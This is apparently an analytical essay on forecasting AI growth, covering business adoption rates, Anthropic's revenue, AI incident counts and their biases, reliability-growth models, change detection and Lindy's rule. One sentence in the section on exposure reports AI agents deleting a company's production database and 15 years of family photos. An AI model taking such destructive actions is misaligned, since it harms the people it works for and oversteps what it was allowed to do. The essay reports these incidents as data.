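Extending the first two averages in a straight line gives 21.0% for the last period, and assuming a constant growth rate gives 21.1%. Both forecasts are more than two percentage points too low. The choice between them hardly mattered over this horizon, because neither allows growth to speed up.

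Firms' own plans were a better guide. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be using AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected the share to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. The actual share was between 20.6% and 21.8% from mid-May to late July and passed 22% in August.

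The series broke again in October 2026, when the Census Bureau, following an executive order, replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence or SI" and a note giving the old name. The next two surveys showed 24.2% and 25.0%. These results rule out a large effect like the one in 2025, but the new wording or noise could explain the small fall from 24.6% to 24.2%.

### Two other measures of business adoption

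The payments company Ramp measures AI adoption using its customers' transaction records. In its AI Index, the share of businesses paying for AI was 46.6% in December 2025, when the Census figure was about 18%. The Ramp share was up 1.6 points from the month before, the largest monthly gain since April. Transaction records avoid the problem of confusing survey questions, but they miss businesses that use only free tools. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of US firms.

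The two levels would lead to different forecasts even if both measures were accurate. Suppose each share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Ramp's series would then be near its inflection point, so its gains would soon start to shrink, while the gains in the Census series would keep growing for years. A forecast of when "business adoption" will slow therefore needs to specify which measure it uses.

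AI use can keep growing after the number of users levels off. Adoption is closer to its ceiling among small-business owners who had taken a Goldman Sachs training programme. The share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026, so the yearly gain fell from 21 points to 9. But The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 18% of the users had fully integrated AI into their core operations. From 2024 to 2026, the share of users who applied it to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% to 42%.

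### Revenue that outran the expected slowdown

Revenue reflects some of that deeper use and is not capped at 100%, but forecasters still assume that its growth rate will fall. Figures from the investment firm ICONIQ suggest that fast-growing software companies lose between a third and a half of their growth rate each time revenue doubles. A projection for OpenAI in late 2025 assumed a similar slowdown because there was no software company that had grown as fast at that size to compare it with.

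Anthropic's accounts provide a test of the rule. Its revenue grew by 1,089% in 2025 to $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). That is nearly 12-fold growth, or about 3.6 doublings. The rule therefore implies growth of 92% to 256% in 2026, which would bring revenue to between $8.8 billion and $16.3 billion for the year. Anthropic's 2026 revenue reached $16.29 billion by the end of June and $33.24 billion by the end of September.

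The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing. US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, but interim results are normally unaudited, and the cover of *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the information may change. OpenAI's figure of about $10 billion in revenue a quarter is also unaudited and comes from a statement by its finance chief, Sarah Friar.

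Long-range forecasts for Anthropic assume that growth will slow much further. By May 2026, press reports had described an internal projection of about $150 billion in revenue for 2029, and outside forecasts included $241 billion for 2030 from an HSBC analyst and $200 billion for 2031 from the investment firm Coatue. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to $68 billion a year. Reaching the three forecasts from there would require growth of only 32%, 39% and 25% a year. Growth has to slow at some point, because three more years at the 2025 rate would take Anthropic's revenue past the present output of the world economy, about $111 trillion. But that limit is so distant that it is almost no help in forecasting growth over the next year.

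The first clear slowdown came in that third quarter. The growth rates come from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026). The first-quarter revenue and the gains below are calculated from the reported totals. All the figures are probably unaudited.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Gain |
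|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.9 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

Based on Anthropic's first two quarters, a constant growth rate would have put third-quarter revenue at $28.3 billion, and a straight line would have put it at $18.5 billion. As with ChatGPT's users, the straight line was closer but still too high. After growing 144% in the second quarter, revenue had to grow by more than 59% in the third to add a record dollar amount again, and it didn't. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, which explains a little of the shortfall. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

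## How should AI incident rates be projected?

An incident count can rise just because people use AI more. A useful projection therefore has to separate growth in use, changes in risk, and changes in how hard people look for incidents. The forecast discussed below models only the recorded total, which it projects to reach 1,902 in 2030. Two projections with slower growth, based on the same figures, give less than half that number.

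### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Human editors decide which submissions qualify and file all reports of one event under a single incident number. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and warns that manual review is slow and favours English-language news and prominent cases.

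The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automated monitor that uses language models to sort each day's news events about AI into incidents (harm has occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated events. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. That average is equivalent to about 3,900 incidents a year, almost eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025.

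The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers a very wide range of events. In November 2026, it listed the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident and a German official's prediction that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years as a hazard.

Small labelling errors could also have a large effect on incident counts. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that about 1,000 AI-related events a day yield around 10 incidents or hazards, although it also gives an average of 30. If 10 are genuine and the language models mislabel just 1% of the other 990, about half of the day's entries would be false. The number of false entries would grow with the volume of AI news even if AI did no more harm. The OECD also says that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a long-running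 story may be counted more than once.

### Why a count is not a rate

An incident count is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% in 2025. If use had doubled, harms per use had fallen by 30% and the share of harms recorded had risen by 10%, the total would have risen by 54%. If use and risk had stayed the same but editors had found 55% more of the harms, it would have risen by 55%. AI would have become safer to use only in the first case, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which case occurred.

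Road traffic is easier to study because governments estimate how far people drive. US road deaths roughly quadrupled, from about 13,000 in 1921 to about 55,000 in 1972. But Americans drove about 23 times as far in 1972, so deaths per mile fell by more than 80%, an improvement a forecaster could not have seen from the death counts alone.

For driverless cars, a similar denominator is miles driven. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had driven about 7 million miles without a human driver by October 2023, 57 million by January 2025 and 127 million by September 2025. It therefore drove about 2.7 times as many miles per month in the last eight months as in the 15 months before. Even if its crashes per mile had halved between those periods, it would have had a third more crashes each month. Waymo estimates that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would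 have had over the same distance.

The AI Incident Database lists robotaxi incidents but not the miles driven, and the number of incidents added each quarter depends heavily on what its editors are researching. They added one robotaxi incident in February–April 2026 and 11 in May–July, but only three of the 11 happened in May–July. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Of the 148 incidents added in May–July, 15 come from Kosovo, because Atherton went back through local coverage after reading about fake election videos there.

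Even in a perfect count, very different harms would carry equal weight. One record concerns a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, and another concerns an automated name-reader that skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony. Weighting incidents by severity would help if people could agree on how severe each one was. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated ten incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

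The OECD provides one denominator, the number of AI-related news events. According to its monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This is some evidence that growing coverage of AI explains part of the rise in the count. But it doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, because product launches and company results also add to AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also uses shares of coverage, and finds that some of its 14 themes are gaining attention and others are losing it, but a theme's harms can grow even as its share falls.

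A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, which does not rely on news reports, found that 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024 and the same share did in 2025. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey relies on business leaders knowing about incidents and admitting to them, and it largely misses harm to the public, such as deepfake scams. It suggests that, in companies' own use of AI, incidents became more frequent at affected firms but did not spread to a larger share of firms.

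### The newest months look too quiet

Incidents enter the AI Incident Database late, so its count for the most recent period is always too low at first. The database's *Apps and Summaries* page charts reporting lag, defined as the time from an incident to its first published report. This excludes the time editors take to find that report and enter it, which may be much longer. In May–July 2026, editors added incidents dated as far back as 2020.

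Atherton's roundups for February–April and May–July 2026 list the date of nearly every new incident. Sorting the incidents by date shows how a false downturn arises.

| Date of incident | Entered February–April | Entered May–July | Total by end of July |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2026 | 45 | 28 | 73 |
| May–July 2026 | | 56 | 56 |

At the end of July, the newer quarter had 56 recorded incidents, 24% more than the 45 recorded for the earlier quarter at the same age. An analyst comparing the two quarters' totals on that date would have seen a 23% fall, from 73 to 56, because editors had had three more months to find the earlier quarter's incidents. If late entries raise the newer quarter's count in the same proportion as the earlier one's, it will reach 56 × 73/45, or about 91, by the end of October.

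The same method can correct the total for 2025. Editors added 33 incidents from 2025 in February–April 2026 and another 41 in May–July. If Stanford HAI took its count of 362 at the beginning of February, which is about when its OECD data end, the corrected total at the end of July was 362 + 33 + 41 = 436, an increase of 20%. If it took the count at the end of April, the count missed only the 41 incidents added in May–July, and the corrected total was 403.

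Neither figure is final. Insurers use this kind of correction for late claims, and they can usually expect fewer late claims for a given year as time passes. Here the second batch of late entries was larger than the first, partly because of the Kosovo search, which produced six of the 41. An analyst who assumed that late entries would soon stop would have corrected too little.

Growth rates should compare counts taken equally long after each year ends. Stanford HAI's total of 233 for 2024 is the same figure it gave a year earlier, so its 2024 and 2025 totals were probably counted at similar points. That would make the 55% growth between them a fair comparison. Adding late entries to the 2024 total but not the 2025 total would understate growth.

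### A forecast of 1,902 incidents

In November 2025, a team from an AI forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database to forecast incidents up to 2030. They fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, in which each year's total varies randomly around an expected value. Its core can be written as

ln(expected incidents) = a + b × year + c × (years since 2021)

The last term is zero up to 2021, so expected incidents multiply by e^b each year until then and by e^(b+c) each year afterwards. The team also let the curve bend slightly, gave recent years more weight and adjusted the results so that the first forecast year could not fall below the last observed one. A second model divided each total among seven kinds of risk.

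The rolling backtest covered 2022, 2023 and 2024. The baseline forecast was the average of the previous three years, scaled up by the recent growth rate. The baseline's 2022 error in this table is calculated from the published averages.

| Year | Recorded | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
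| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model had a lower average error than the baseline only because of 2024; the baseline was more accurate in the other two years. The baseline was also easy to beat on a growing series, because it takes an average centred two years before the forecast year and adds only one year's growth. If incidents grew by 45% every year, it would always be about 28% too low. A forecaster who repeated the previous year's growth would have predicted 227 for 2024, an error of 12 compared with the model's 11.

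Hindsight may also have helped the model. The team put the breakpoint at 2021 because counts had risen sharply from about then, which a forecaster at the end of 2021 couldn't have known. With the formula above, the post-2021 term is zero in all the data available for the 2022 forecast, so that forecast doesn't test the faster growth rate. The 2023 forecast had one year of data after the breakpoint and the 2024 forecast had two. The team apparently also used the database as it stood in 2025, including late entries that nobody had at the time. Weekly copies of the database go back to March 2021 and would allow a fairer test.

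The uncertainty range has an even weaker basis. The team widened their 90% intervals until all three test years fell inside, then called the intervals well calibrated. But even without this widening, intervals that capture the outcome only half the time would contain all three test years one time in eight.

All three forecasts were too low, but so few tests are only weak evidence of bias. The next year's forecast, however, was also too low.

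### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The team gave two figures for 2025: 215 in the text and a forecast of 302 in the table, which lists 215 for 2024. The text most likely has the wrong year, because 215 is also the 2024 result in the backtest. The mistake affects the headline claim that incidents would increase six- to elevenfold within five years, which uses 215 as its baseline. Measured from 302, the forecast range of 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030 is a four- to eightfold increase.

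The forecast of 302 for 2025 was too low, even though most of the year was over when the team published it. Booth (2026) reports in Time that incidents had passed the 2024 total by October. Stanford HAI's first count of 362 was 20% above the forecast, and the corrected total was 33% to 44% above it. Part of the gap comes from different data for 2024, for which the team had 215 incidents and Stanford HAI had 233. Comparing growth rates largely removes that difference, but the forecast growth of 40% was still below the recorded 55%.

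The team forecast 438 incidents for 2026. By mid-November the newest record in the AI Incident Database was number 1828, so editors had added 467 since the start of February. Many of those concern earlier years; of the 257 added by the end of July, 153 were dated 2026. If 60% to 80% of the other 210 were also from 2026, the database held about 280 to 320 incidents from that year, plus any January incidents that editors had entered in January. Scaling up for the last six weeks of the year gives 320 to 365, and adding 20% for late entries, as in 2025, gives about 380 to 440.

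The forecast is at the top of that range, so it may be about right or somewhat too high. Surprisingly, the range would also mean little or no growth from 2025, which may already have had 436 incidents. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the share of new entries dated 2026 is a guess, and another search through old coverage could add dozens of incidents.

The forecasts by type of risk deserve even less trust. In the team's table, the three smallest categories rise from 26 incidents in 2024 to 80 in 2025, while deliberate misuse, the largest category, falls from 83 to 76. The likely cause is that the team pulled each category's share towards an equal split, which can stabilise forecasts of small categories but seems to have inflated them here.

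### Three routes to 2030

From 2025 on, the team's median forecasts grow by about 45% a year, close to a constant-growth projection. The next table compares them with two slower alternatives. One starts from 302 incidents and damps the 45% growth rate by applying the damped-trend formula to logarithms, with a φ of 0.8. The other is linear and adds 87 incidents a year, the difference between 215 and 302.

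| Year | Team's forecast | Damped growth | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 302 | 302 | 302 |
| 2026 | 438 | 407 | 389 |
| 2027 | 628 | 516 | 476 |
| 2028 | 907 | 624 | 563 |
| 2030 | 1,902 | 820 | 737 |

The team's 90% interval for 2030 starts at 1,250, so it excludes both alternatives. The interval mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast incidents will grow if growth keeps its present form. The team acknowledge that incidents can increase forever in their model, although they expect the rate to level off once everyone who is going to use AI is using it.

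One more year of data changes all three projections. If they start from Stanford HAI's totals of 233 and 362, the straight line reaches about 1,010 incidents in 2030, damped growth about 1,180 and constant growth about 3,280. Even the straight-line figure is higher than both slow projections in the table. A forecaster who chose the right growth shape could still be far off because the starting figures were too low.

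For a while, incident counts won't show which of the three projections is most accurate. In 2026, the highest projection is only 13% above the lowest, while late entries may have raised the 2025 total by 20%. The gap between the team's forecast and the damped-growth projection is 22% in 2027, close to the size of that revision, and 45% in 2028. But a reasonably complete count for 2028 won't exist until the second half of 2029.

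Data on exposure could help sooner. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by half in the year to September 2026. If that were typical of AI use, and if risk per user and reporting stayed the same, incidents would have grown by about half too. A slowdown in user growth would then be an early reason to prefer one of the lower routes. But user counts miss part of the exposure, because an AI agent that can delete files or move money creates more opportunities for harm than a chatbot that only answers questions. Atherton noticed a cluster of incidents involving agents in early 2026, including ones where they deleted a company's production database and 15 years of family photos.

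Projections should also account for the effort that goes into recording incidents. According to the forecasting team, a single person compiled about half the reports in the database. If that person's time limits how many incidents are recorded, recorded incidents could grow linearly while harm grows exponentially. The number of new records per quarter is consistent with limited capacity for part of the period. It was 101 in August–October 2025, by the numbering in Atherton's roundup, then 108, 109 and 148. A better series would come from searching the same news outlets with the same effort every month and counting only incidents that editors find within, say, 90 days. It would still miss many incidents, but in a similar way each month.

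### Models in which failures become rarer

Reliability engineers have long used models in which the rate of failures falls as people find and fix faults. Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto proposed a widely used version for software in 1979. A program starts with an expected a faults, and testing exposes each remaining fault at a rate b. Programmers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure. The expected total of failures by time t is then

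expected failures = a(1 − e^(−bt))

New failures arrive at the rate ab·e^(−bt), which falls towards zero as fewer faults remain in the program. The cumulative number of failures therefore has a ceiling, a. As with other curves that have ceilings, the main difficulty is that early data provide little information about where the ceiling is.

Another model has no ceiling. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that cumulative failures of several machines followed a straight line when he plotted them against operating time with both axes logarithmic. Larry Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model:

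expected failures = λt^β

Here λ sets the scale, and the exponent β shows whether reliability is changing. The failure rate is constant if β is 1, falls over time if β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1. With a β of 0.5, for example, doubling the operating time raises total failures by only 41%.

In the next table, both models have the same totals for the first two years. The first model uses a = 100 and b = 0.5 per year, and the second uses β = 0.68.

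| Total failures after | Goel–Okumoto | Duane–Crow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39 | 39 |
| 2 years | 63 | 63 |
| 3 years | 78 | 83 |
| 5 years | 92 | 118 |
| 10 years | 99 | 190 |

After ten years, the first model expects one more failure at most, while the second still expects more than ten a year.

An analyst can estimate β by hand. If n failures occur at operating times t₁ to tₙ and observation stops at time T, the estimate is

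β = n / [ln(T/t₁) + … + ln(T/tₙ)]

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots fails after 10, 30, 80, 200 and 400 thousand kilometres, and the record ends at 600 thousand. The logarithms add up to 10.6, so β is about 0.47. The fleet has averaged one failure per 120,000 km, but its current rate under the model, β × n/T, is one per 255,000 km. Five failures are far too few for a precise estimate, but the example shows why an average over the whole record can make an improving system look worse than it now is.

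Whether β shows a worsening or improving record can depend on whether t measures calendar time or use. If incidents grow by 55% a year, β is above 1 in calendar time, which indicates a worsening record. If use also doubles every year, β measured against cumulative use approaches ln 1.55/ln 2, or 0.63, as the record gets longer. This value is below 1, which indicates improvement, because risk per use is falling by about 22% a year. A projection for AI should use exposure wherever it has been measured, then convert the result to a yearly count with a separate forecast of use.

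In both models, the rate normally falls because people remove faults faster than new ones appear. Developers often replace an AI model within months, and the replacement can introduce new faults. If updates add c faults a year in the Goel–Okumoto model, the number of remaining faults settles at c/b, where developers remove faults as fast as updates add them, and failures continue indefinitely at c a year. An analyst who fitted the original formula to the first few years of falling rates would wrongly expect the rate to approach zero. In practice, one fault may cause many incidents before anyone fixes it, so quicker repairs would still reduce harm.

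Deliberate misuse fits the models even less well. Scams and impersonation were the largest group of new incidents in Atherton's roundup for May–July 2026, at 27 of 148. A convincing deepfake usually comes from software working as intended, so there may be no fault to remove, and a scammer whose video is taken down can make another. If incidents in that category fell, the cause would more likely be better policing, warier victims or less press interest.

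The models are better justified for a single system whose exposure is measured and whose failures can be repaired by its maker. Robotaxis come close to meeting these conditions. After a Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke in June 2026, the company recalled its software to improve detection of heavy smoke. An analyst could count such failures per million miles, fit β separately to each major software version, and check whether the rate jumps when a new version is released or the service expands to another city. If it does, the next forecast should start from the new rate instead of continuing the old decline.

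## When is it right to keep the old trend?

A single bad forecast rarely shows whether growth has changed or the measurement was off, and forecasters have to make their next projection before they find out. Keeping the old trend is often the better choice, because most misses come from noise. How long forecasters should keep it depends on whether the errors in the new readings are independent, how much harm switching too early or too late would do, and how well anyone understands the causes of the growth.

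### Three bad readings

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a trend has just broken. If it has, the next three readings should fall 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations below the old line, because slower growth opens a widening gap. Exactly those readings then arrive. If the errors are normal and independent, a reading x standard deviations below the line multiplies the odds of a break by

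e^(μx − μ²/2)

where μ is the shortfall that the break predicts. The odds start at 1 to 9. The first reading multiplies them by 1.6, the second by 7.4 and the third by 90, so the probability of a break goes from 10% to 15%, then 58%, then 99%.

The first reading barely changes the probability that the trend has broken, because a broken trend and an intact one predict almost the same value for it. If the reading had landed exactly on the old line, that probability would have fallen only to 6%. A forecaster who barely changes the forecast after the first reading and abandons the trend after the third is therefore updating correctly, although others may see this as stubbornness and then panic.

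Suppose readings of AI time horizons have a standard deviation of a factor of two, and growth slows from a doubling every four months to one every eight. The gap between the old trend and the new one is then one doubling, or one standard deviation, after eight months, two after 16 months and three after two years. With one reading every eight months, it would take two years to become 99% sure that the growth rate had halved.

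More frequent readings would help if their errors were independent, but METR gives all AI systems the same tasks. The next table shows the same three readings under different assumptions about the errors.

| Errors | After reading 1 | After reading 2 | After reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15% | 58% | 99% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every two readings | 15% | 45% | 94% |
| Independent, but slope of the old line uncertain | 14% | 25% | 35% |

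The correlated errors in the middle row weaken the evidence only a little. An error common to all readings shifts them by the same amount, so it can't easily produce a widening gap. At a correlation of 0.9, the widening gap would even be stronger evidence than if the errors were independent.

In the last row, the forecaster may have drawn the old line too steeply. The slope has a standard error of half a standard deviation per reading, so an error in the slope could produce the same widening gap between the line and the readings as a break would. The probability of a break therefore never passes 45%, however many more readings follow the predicted path. A similar problem would arise if METR increasingly misjudged the length of its longest tasks as systems moved up to them. More readings from the same measure would share that error, so a forecaster needs a different measure to rule it out.

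### Late alarms and false alarms

Statisticians who monitor factories, networks and epidemics face the same decision every time a reading comes in. Many use a cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. For readings that may have shifted downwards, it can be written as

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + x − k)

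Here x is again the shortfall in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary bad luck. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the analyst wants to detect, so 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. A smaller k is better for detecting small shifts but slower for large ones. The sum never goes below zero, so a long run of good readings can't offset later shortfalls and hide a break. With k at 0.5, the readings of 1, 2 and 3 would bring the sum to 0.5, 2 and 4.5.

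Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the choice of threshold with simulated readings whose average rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th. No one could see such a change by eye. In their example a CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 readings later, while a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at reading 112. (Their version multiplies the sum by the size of the shift, so these thresholds are on a different scale from the ones below.)

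The next table uses a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, with a k of 0.5 and a lasting shift of one standard deviation.

| Threshold | Average readings until a false alarm, if nothing changes | Average readings until detection, after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |

Each step up makes false alarms about three times rarer and delays detection by two readings. The delay can't be avoided with a cleverer rule. Xie and colleagues give a theorem that, when false alarms are rare, the average delay is at least about

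ln(average readings between false alarms) / D

where D measures how different readings look before and after the change. For a shift of d standard deviations in normal readings, D is d²/2. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the delay.

Factories may take thousands of readings, but a forecaster of frontier AI might get six independent ones a year. At that rate, a threshold of 4 would give a false alarm once in 56 years and take 17 months to detect a real change. A threshold of 2 would give a false alarm every six or seven years and detect a real change in nine months. The higher threshold makes little sense when growth has probably changed pace at least once since 2024.

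### Whose mistake costs more?

The right threshold also depends on what the forecaster will do after an alarm. For a single decision, let F be the cost of acting on a break that didn't happen and M the cost of ignoring one that did. Acting is better when

probability of a break > F / (F + M)

Suppose a company is deciding whether to cancel an order for computer chips because AI progress may have slowed. If cancelling by mistake would cost it three times as much as buying chips it doesn't need, it should cancel only if the probability of a slowdown is at least 75%. An analyst deciding whether to add a warning to a published forecast might think a missing warning is four times as bad as a needless one, and should add it at 20%. After the second reading in the example, the probability is 58%, so the analyst should add the warning but the company should keep its order, even though they agree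 about the evidence.

The formula can also measure how much people overreact. In the most stable and noisy setting of the regime-shift experiments, students switched their guesses when the chance of a change was 11%. That would have been sensible only if missing a change were about eight times as bad as wrongly calling one, but the two errors counted equally in the experiment.

A forecaster can usually also wait for another reading. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) give the best rule for when to stop waiting, assuming a fixed penalty for each reading of delay, another for a false alarm, and the same chance of a break before each reading. The forecaster should wait until the probability that a break has occurred passes a fixed threshold, which is higher when the penalty for a false alarm is larger. They simulated this rule for a shift of one standard deviation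 and a 1% chance of a break at each reading.

| Probability required | Chance that the alarm is false | Average delay in readings |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 18.6 |

These results apply when the forecaster knows what readings look like before and after a change. People forecasting AI know neither well, so they will detect changes later or raise more false alarms than in these results.

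### How much old data to keep

Even when a trend has broken, estimating the new growth rate only from data after the break can make forecasts worse, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Including older readings biases the estimate of the new growth rate towards the old one, but it also reduces the effect of noise, which is large when the record since the break is short.

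In the simplest case, a forecaster averages past yearly growth rates to predict the next. With v₁ readings from before the break and v₂ from after it, the expected squared error of that average, as a multiple of the noise variance, is

(v₁ / (v₁ + v₂))² × d² + 1 / (v₁ + v₂)

where d is the size of the break in standard deviations of the noise. The first term is the bias from old data and the second is the remaining noise. The table assumes four readings since the break.

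| Size of break, d | 4 new readings only | 4 new and 4 old | 4 new and 20 old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 2.82 |

After a small break, a forecaster who missed it and averaged all 24 readings would do better than one who knew its exact date and kept only the last four, but ignoring a large break leads to very large errors. Pesaran and Timmermann prove, under simplifying assumptions, that forecasters should give old data more weight when the break is small, when few readings have come since, and when readings became noisier at the break.

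In practice the forecaster has to estimate the date and size of the break from the same noisy data. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods on simulated series, running each experiment 5,000 times. One method used the estimated break to compute the best mix of old and new data. It usually did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because errors in the estimates made the mix less accurate. Another method, pooling, required no estimate of the break date, because it averaged forecasts made from every possible starting date.

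With 100 observations and a break after the 75th, these are the changes in mean squared forecast error compared with using all the data:

| What changed | New data only, estimated break date | Pooling over all starting dates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +2% | +3% |
| A small change in one coefficient | −14% | −21% |
| Larger changes in two coefficients | −51% | −35% |
| Only the noise, which grew | +21% | +4% |

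Pooling was never the best method for a large break, but it was never far wrong, so it is useful when the forecaster can't tell which row applies.

The 2024 acceleration in METR's time horizons looks like a large break in the trend, and more than two years of readings have followed it, so there is little reason to lower the forecast because of data from 2019. The suspected second acceleration, at Anthropic since October 2025, is much more recent, and the newest horizons are the noisiest, so a forecaster should still give some weight to the pace before it, even if METR is right that the pace has changed.

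### Lindy's rule

All of these methods test for a break that has already happened. A forecaster also needs a probability that an intact trend will break soon, such as the 10% in the first example. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, suggests Lindy's rule for anyone who treats AI progress as a black box. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and gives it a 22% chance of ending within another two years.

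The figure follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend lasts T years in total and has lasted a years so far, the share already over, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend survives another s years if T is more than a + s, which means that a/T is less than a/(a + s). Therefore

chance of surviving another s years = a / (a + s)

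If a trend has lasted seven years (a = 7), its chance of lasting at least two more (s = 2) is 7/(7 + 2), or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends within two years. Its chance of lasting another seven years is one half.

Alexander says that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. The 22% fits only if "average" means the median, since the mean remaining life under this formula is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long alien technology might remain detectable, uses the mean instead. It derives a power law from the assumption that expected remaining life is proportional to age. If the two are equal, the chance of survival is (a/(a + s))². A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, almost double Alexander's figure.

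The start date matters about as much. Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary and says the trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape. By that standard, the count restarted with the acceleration of 2024.

| Trend dated from | Age in late 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| First modern deep-learning successes, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| The usual start of the scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
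| Acceleration in the capabilities index, April 2024 | 2.5 years | 44% |
| Suspected acceleration at Anthropic, October 2025 | 1 year | 67% |

The rule is therefore a poor argument for expecting the newest and fastest trend to last. It also doesn't predict whether growth will speed up or slow down. Either change ends the trend, so the 44% isn't the probability of a slowdown.

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticizes the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's version of the same arithmetic. In 1993 Gott predicted with 95% confidence that the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, would continue for between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. The paper objects that anyone could succeed with such a wide interval, and that the real test is the high probability the rule gives to very long lives. Gott's rule gave *Nature* a one-in-ten chance of lasting more than another 1,107 years. It gives a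 seven-year-old AI trend the same chance of lasting more than another 63 years, or 189 more doublings at one every four months.

Knowledge of a trend's typical lifetime or physical limits should override Lindy's rule. If trends of this kind break at a constant rate and last five years on average, the chance of a break within two years is 33%, however old the trend is. If growth in AI depends on computing power that rises fourfold a year, ten more years of growth would require about a million times as much computing power. Lindy's rule gives the trend a 41% chance of lasting that long, because the formula doesn't include limits on chips, electricity or money. Alexander accepts this, since he recommends the rule only when there is no model to use.

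### Can the causes of growth date a slowdown?

The most explicit attempt to date an AI slowdown from its causes comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from two observations about 2019–2025: time horizons grew at a constant rate, and so did the computing power that companies used for research and training. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute, and improvements get harder to find. The growth rate of algorithms then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Compute thus drives progress both directly and through better algorithms, and the result is simple:

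growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

The constant c comes from past data. If compute growth halves, the horizon's growth rate also halves, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small versions of two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same while compute varies. The model predicts that plotting the horizon against compute on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The lines flattened slightly at the top, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive because it covered only two families.

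In a forecast based on OpenAI's own spending plans, as reported by the press in September 2025, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly after that. A 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon comes seven years later than the simple trend implies.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the growth towards them falls in the slow period. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that. A milestone four doublings away arrives only four months later than under the old trend, while one eight doublings away arrives 32 months later.

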